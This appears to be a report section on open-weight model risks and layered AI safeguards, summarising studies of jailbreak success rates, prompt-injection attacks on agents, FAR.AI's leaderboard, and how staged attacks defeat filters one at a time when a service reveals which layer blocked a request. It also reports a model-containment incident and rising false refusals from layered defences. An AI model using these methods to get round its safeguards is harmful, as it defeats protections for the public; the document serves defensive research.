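Supporters of open weights value scrutiny, privacy and independence. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internal calculations, which a hosted service rarely allows, and check its developer's claims. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks of open weights seriously, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. But the weights alone don't allow complete scrutiny, because most developers keep the training data private.

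A hospital that can't send patient records to another company can keep them private by running the model on its own machines instead of using a supplier such as Fireworks. Independence matters to customers whose provider may withdraw a service they have built on, as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning. It also matters to speakers of languages that large developers neglect, who can adapt an open model themselves. Tse and colleagues add that network defenders can run and modify open models without relying on a few companies.

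The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that the release can't be undone, and some of the harm has already happened. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, thinks guardrails can probably be removed from every open-weight model, so releasing one could be catastrophic. He also reports a pilot test in which almost a third of AI models' answers gave meaningful help to someone preparing a terrorist attack. The models still had their guardrails, so the figure is better evidence that refusals are unreliable than that open weights make matters worse. Measuring the effect of openness would require comparing the help available from an altered open model with what a terrorist could already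 get from a hosted model or a search engine.

Some organisations on both sides have something to gain. Z.AI and Thinking Machines Lab build their businesses partly on open models, while companies that sell access to closed models benefit from rules that limit open competitors. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed, and most practical proposals now lie between the two.

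Supporters of releasing weights have the better case when a model is well below the frontier, because withholding it would deprive many people of its benefits and barely hinder an attacker. Their case is much weaker for a model that could be retrained to help a novice make a biological weapon. No safeguard has yet been shown to stop a determined attacker from retraining such a model, and a hospital can usually get the privacy it needs from a less capable one.

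## Why are defences layered, and how much does each layer add?

Companies layer their defences because one layer can catch an attack that another misses, and because different layers can deal with attackers who have different levels of access to the model. How much a new layer adds depends on whether it catches attacks that the existing layers miss. In a November 2026 test on a small open-weight model, a second defence on the input cut the success rate of attacks by about two percentage points, while a check on the output cut it by almost nine.

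### Redundancy and coverage

A company that checks both the prompts sent to its chatbot and the chatbot's answers gets redundancy against attackers who send requests through its servers, because the second check may catch an attack that the first misses. Securing the servers that hold the model's weights adds coverage, because it defends against a different attacker, one who wants to copy the model.

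Adding more layers against one kind of attack doesn't extend protection to other kinds. A company might use five filters to make its chatbot very hard to jailbreak, but a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without them. The filters may also miss a prompt injection if they look for dangerous chemistry and the hidden instruction tells an assistant to forward an invoice.

Having only one defence against each kind of attacker is also risky, because each attacker then needs to find only one weakness.

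### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that a request gets through only if every layer misses it, and that the layers fail independently, so that beating one layer doesn't make an attack any more likely to beat the next. The share of attacks that get past all of them is then the product of the layers' miss rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

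Real layers rarely fail independently. Their developers may have trained them on similar examples, or several layers may rely on the judgement of one model. Suppose that half of each layer's misses come from attacks that beat every layer, such as requests in a disguise that none of them can read. These attacks make up 5% of the total, and adding layers does nothing to stop them. If m is each layer's miss rate, s the share of attacks that beat every layer and n the number of layers, the overall miss rate is

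s + (1 − s) × ((m − s)/(1 − s))ⁿ

With m = 0.1, s = 0.05 and n = 3, this comes to 5.01%, about fifty times worse than 0.1%.

| Layers | Attacks missed if failures are independent | Attacks missed if half of each layer's misses are shared | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 4.9% |

The last column assumes that each layer wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, and that one flag is enough to block a request. With shared failures, going from two layers to five hardly affects the attacker but more than doubles the number of harmless requests blocked. If the layers all flagged the same harmless requests, the total would stay at 1%. Anthropic's two-stage classifier avoids this increase because it blocks a request only when both stages flag it.

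These figures are averages over a fixed collection of attacks, but a real attacker doesn't pick from the collection at random. An attacker who can keep trying will look for the 5% that get past every layer and, once they find one, may be able to reuse it.

### An output check and a second input defence

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured what each layer contributed on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The input layer combines spotlighting, which here marks the user's whole message as data, with a self-reminder that restates the model's safety obligations. In the output layer, the same model rereads its answer in a fresh context, without the user's prompt, and a refusal replaces the answer if the model judges it harmful.

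They tested the defences on 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In the fixed test, each model saw one prepared prompt per request. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote the prompts, read the replies and had up to ten attempts at each request. It could only send and read text. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
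|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Input layer and output check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Bayoumi and colleagues saved every answer that the output check suppressed, so they could work out how the input layer would have done by itself. In the fixed test on Qwen, spotlighting and the self-reminder together let through 18.3% of attacks, hardly better than the 20.3% for spotlighting alone. Adding the output check cut the rate to 9.7% on Qwen, and from 6.0% to 4.0% on Llama.

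The two input defences overlap, so together they stop fewer attacks than two independent layers would. On Qwen, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate to 60% of its undefended level, and the self-reminder reduced it to 69%. If these effects had been independent, the combination would have let through about 14% of attacks instead of 18.3%. On Llama, the same calculation gives 2.6%, but the measured rate was 6.0%. With 300 requests, chance could account for part of these gaps.

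Bayoumi and colleagues explain that the two input defences overlap because both work only if the model follows an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. An attacker who can get the model to ignore one instruction can probably get it to ignore the other. The attacker's prompt can't reach the output check, but the attacker can still try to get an answer in a form the check won't recognise.

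They also found that when the adaptive attacker beat spotlighting on Qwen, it beat the self-reminder on the same request 73% of the time. But it beat the self-reminder on 60.3% of all requests, so we would expect an overlap of about 60% even if the two defences failed independently.

The output check was unreliable. With ten attempts, the attacker still beat the full defence on 45.0% of requests on Qwen, but only 11.7% on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute the difference to the model having to judge its own answers, which makes the check only as good as the model's ability to recognise harm. Even on Llama, the attacker's success rate was only slightly lower against the full defence than against the self-reminder alone (11.7% against 16.3%), and the difference could be due to chance.

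With the extra protection, false refusals on 250 harmless prompts worded to look dangerous rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary traffic would produce far fewer false refusals, but the defences clearly increase them. Each further layer also reduced attacks less for the same increase in false refusals. On Qwen, for each percentage point added to the false refusal rate, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell by 11.7 points with the self-reminder, 6.3 points with spotlighting and 2.9 points with the full defence.

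The input layer caused most of the false refusals. The output check caused only 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. One input defence plus the output check might therefore keep most of the protection with fewer false refusals. The best input defence would depend on the model, though. On Llama, the self-reminder resisted the adaptive attacker much better than spotlighting, but it also refused 22.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 13.6% for spotlighting.

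In an earlier version of the defence, Bayoumi and colleagues tried to spare honest users by applying the input defences only to prompts that a classifier judged risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe. Those requests skipped all the input defences and produced 73% of the successful attacks.

### Which layer stops an attack on an agent

An agent has at least two layers of defence. The model may refuse a malicious instruction, and if it doesn't, the software around the model may still block the action. An overall attack success rate doesn't show which layer stopped the failed attacks, so a developer can't use it alone to decide which layer to improve.

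Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separated the two by recording all the traffic between agent programs and the models behind them. The experiment used three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each running on five Chinese models. In every attack, another agent sent the target an apparently legitimate task that concealed malicious instructions, with the aim of stealing decoy files. Three kinds of attack, repeated 20 times on each of the 15 combinations, made 900 attempts:

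- In 50.1%, the model refused.
- In 13.8%, the model began to carry out the malicious instructions and then stopped of its own accord.
- In 9.1%, the model complied fully but the agent software blocked the result.
- In 27.0%, the attack succeeded.

The software looks like a minor layer here because it could block an attack only after the model had complied, which happened in 36.1% of the attempts. It stopped a quarter of those, so removing it, with everything else unchanged, would have raised the attack success rate from 27.0% to 36.1%.

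The agent programs differed a great deal, even though all three used the same five models.

| Agent program | Model refused at once | Model or software stopped the attack later | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Claude Code as against OpenClaw, even though Claude Code had the higher refusal rate. OpenClaw made up for its low refusal rate by stopping attacks at later stages.

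Han attributes Hermes's high refusal rate to a label that marks the sender as untrusted when Hermes passes the model a message from another agent. OpenClaw's label identifies the message only as coming from another agent, and Claude Code, which doesn't support the messaging protocol Han used, adds no label. In further tests, labelling untrusted content made the models markedly better at recognising malicious instructions. The layers in an agent therefore interact, in this case to the defender's advantage, because a label that blocks nothing itself makes the model's own defence more effective.

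Han designed the attacks to produce a mix of outcomes, not as many successes as possible, so the 27% success rate is not an estimate of the danger to real agents. Han also let any sender with valid credentials deliver any task. A company could limit which actions each sender can request, and this would stop some attacks before they reached the model.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Neither of those studies covers the heavily defended models that leading companies sell. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, compares four of them: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI tested all four in June and July 2026 through the companies' ordinary APIs.

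They wrote 360 harmful requests, or "attacker goals", 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical information that is harmful in itself, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. The team then combined 67 simple jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

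Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team first tried each attack on eight of the 72 requests in each area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, they used all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
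|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's attacks did best in the same areas as the random ones, so skill mostly made existing weaknesses easier to exploit.

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker who wants one dependable jailbreak also has to confirm that it works, and gains less from ten variations on one idea than from ten different ideas. Allowing for both, Timm and colleagues estimate that one costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the area and excluding biology. All these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

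The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical lower bound that depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If the search had found nothing after twice as many attempts, the bound would have been higher. The figure therefore can't show which of the two stronger models is safer.

### Did layers make the difference?

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers to ChatGPT Agent that July. The previous models from both companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 attacks.

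Timm and colleagues also sent the 360 requests without any jailbreak and counted how many the service blocked before the model wrote anything. A block at that point is more direct evidence that an outer layer acted. The table shows the share of requests blocked this way alongside the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak. "Held" means that the random search found no universal jailbreak.

| Area | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
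|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100%, held | 90%, held | 99%, held | 82%, held |
| Cyber | 100%, held | 88%, held | 0%, $581 | 0%, $206 |
| Chemical | 100%, held | 1%, held | 1%, $307 | 39%, $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100%, held | 11%, held | 0%, $393 | 6%, $136 |
| Explosives | 100%, held | 8%, held | 0%, $316 | 0%, $164 |

In biology, all four services blocked most plain requests before the model answered, and the random search failed against all of them. The search succeeded against Gemini and Grok in every other area, where they blocked few requests or none. This pattern is consistent with the outer layer providing much of the protection.

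The chemistry row fits the pattern less well. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks even though its outer layer blocked only 1% of plain requests, so it must have had some other protection, perhaps better refusal training or checks that run while the model is writing. Grok blocked 39% of the chemistry requests, far more than in its other weak areas, yet chemistry was still the cheapest area to break it in.

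The biology row may also overstate the models' robustness. Timm and colleagues used an automated judge to decide which attacks had worked, and it missed a third of the biology successes that human reviewers identified. A jailbreak that worked every time could therefore have scored about 67%, below the 75% threshold. This probably doesn't fully explain the biology result, because the judge also missed 27% of the successes in explosives, where the search still found cheap jailbreaks.

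These comparisons are between whole products. The four models differ in their training and in how much time and money their developers have spent on safety. Measuring what layering contributed would require switching off one layer at a time and repeating the attacks, which only the developers can do.

The tests also left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. This is a large omission, since allowing ten attempts in Bayoumi and colleagues' test on Qwen raised the success rate against the layered defence from 9.7% to 45.0%. UK AISI's automated attack on an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers was of the kind that FAR.AI excluded. The tests therefore show that Claude and GPT, unlike their rivals, can resist common jailbreaks used unmodified, but leave open whether they can resist a patient attacker.

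Even perfect layers on Claude would do little about an attacker who can get the same help from Grok for $58. FAR.AI's announcement makes this point about hosted models, and it applies more strongly to open ones. The FAR.AI team used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are public, to write many of its test requests and the sample answers for its marking schemes. The model complied, though the team didn't check how accurate its answers were.

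### Hiding which layer blocked a request

Layers protect much less if an attacker can defeat them one by one. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues) tested a staged attack on a pipeline of filters that had blocked every earlier attack on one dataset. It reports that the staged attack succeeded in 71% of cases, and in 33% when the researchers developed it without access to the pipeline.

A service can make attacks much easier by revealing which layer blocked a request. Suppose there are three independent layers and one attempt in 100 gets past each. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about a million attempts, on average, to get past all three at once. If the service reveals which layer blocked each attempt, the attacker can work on one layer at a time, and about 300 attempts may be enough if the methods that beat each layer can be combined. A company should therefore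 return the same refusal whichever layer acted, and after a similar delay, since a prompt filter usually responds sooner than an output filter.

The companies on FAR.AI's leaderboard don't fully hide which layer stopped a request. On all four services, Timm and colleagues could tell whether the service had blocked a request before the model started or the model had refused it. Honest developers want this information because it helps them fix their own products. A company could keep the details in its logs and share them with customers it has verified.

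Bayoumi and colleagues doubt that less informative refusals would help. On 100 of the requests to Qwen, they hid the replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. The attacker still beat the layered defence on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies, and the difference could be due to chance. But the replies never showed which layer had blocked an attempt, so the experiment doesn't test whether hiding that information would help.

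Repeated attempts did help their attacker. On the first attempt, its success rate was within 7 points of the rate in the fixed test, and nearly all of the rise came on later attempts. Limiting the attacker to one attempt would therefore have protected Qwen more than all the input and output defences together did under ten attempts. No real company can enforce that limit, but monitoring and identity checks, unlike another filter, do restrict the number of attempts.

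### How developers and standards specify layers

In November 2026, OpenAI described the defences it uses at each stage of a model's life in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it confines models to isolated environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the safeguards have to deal with misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model, on a much larger scale. According to EconoTimes, an incident in July involving Hugging Face had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The danger there came from the model, so filters on customers' prompts would not have addressed it.

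OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, have different layers because they can act on a user's accounts. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace for each agent, secure sign-ins, user-set rules, and a separate check before the agent acts. The check could stop a harmful action even if an injected instruction had led the model to attempt it, much as the agent software did in Han's tests.

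FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, along with the leaderboard. The standard sets a result and leaves developers to choose how they reach it. To meet it, a model must not give dependable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to any known or easily found attack of the listed types. Timm and colleagues recommend five measures:

- Monitor the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which may reveal a harmful reply even if the reply itself is in code.
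- Monitor the model's activations.
- Use independent input and output filters that take the whole conversation into account.
- Train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.
- Test combinations of jailbreak techniques as well as single ones.

At least two developers already use defences of this kind, so the standard requires nothing new. FAR.AI calls the standard a floor. Models that fail it are easy to break, and passing it doesn't guarantee security.

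The leaderboard scores only harmful requests, which could encourage poor design, because a service that refused every question about chemistry would score very well. Claude Fable 5 blocked all 360 plain requests, but Anthropic later had to loosen the model's biology safeguards.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that developers publish false positive rates on harmless prompts alongside the results of attacks, and that they allow vetted researchers more access, with extra oversight. Developers would also report on each major deployment instead of once per model, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms or to different customers. For example, a trusted customer with relaxed filters faces fewer layers of defence than the public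 does.

GovAI also notes in its proposal that current evaluations mostly test safeguards on the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Its preliminary framework would assess all of these and combine the results into "safeguard levels", showing whether a deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. That is a better question than whether a model is secure in general, but answering it requires knowing how often the layers fail together.

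Nobody yet knows how much each layer adds well enough to say which layers a developer should have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body, sorts safeguards by function but makes no claim about the best combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. Developers could supply some of the missing evidence without much effort. A company that saved the answers each of its filters suppressed, as Bayoumi and colleagues did, could publish how many attacks each filter caught that the others missed.
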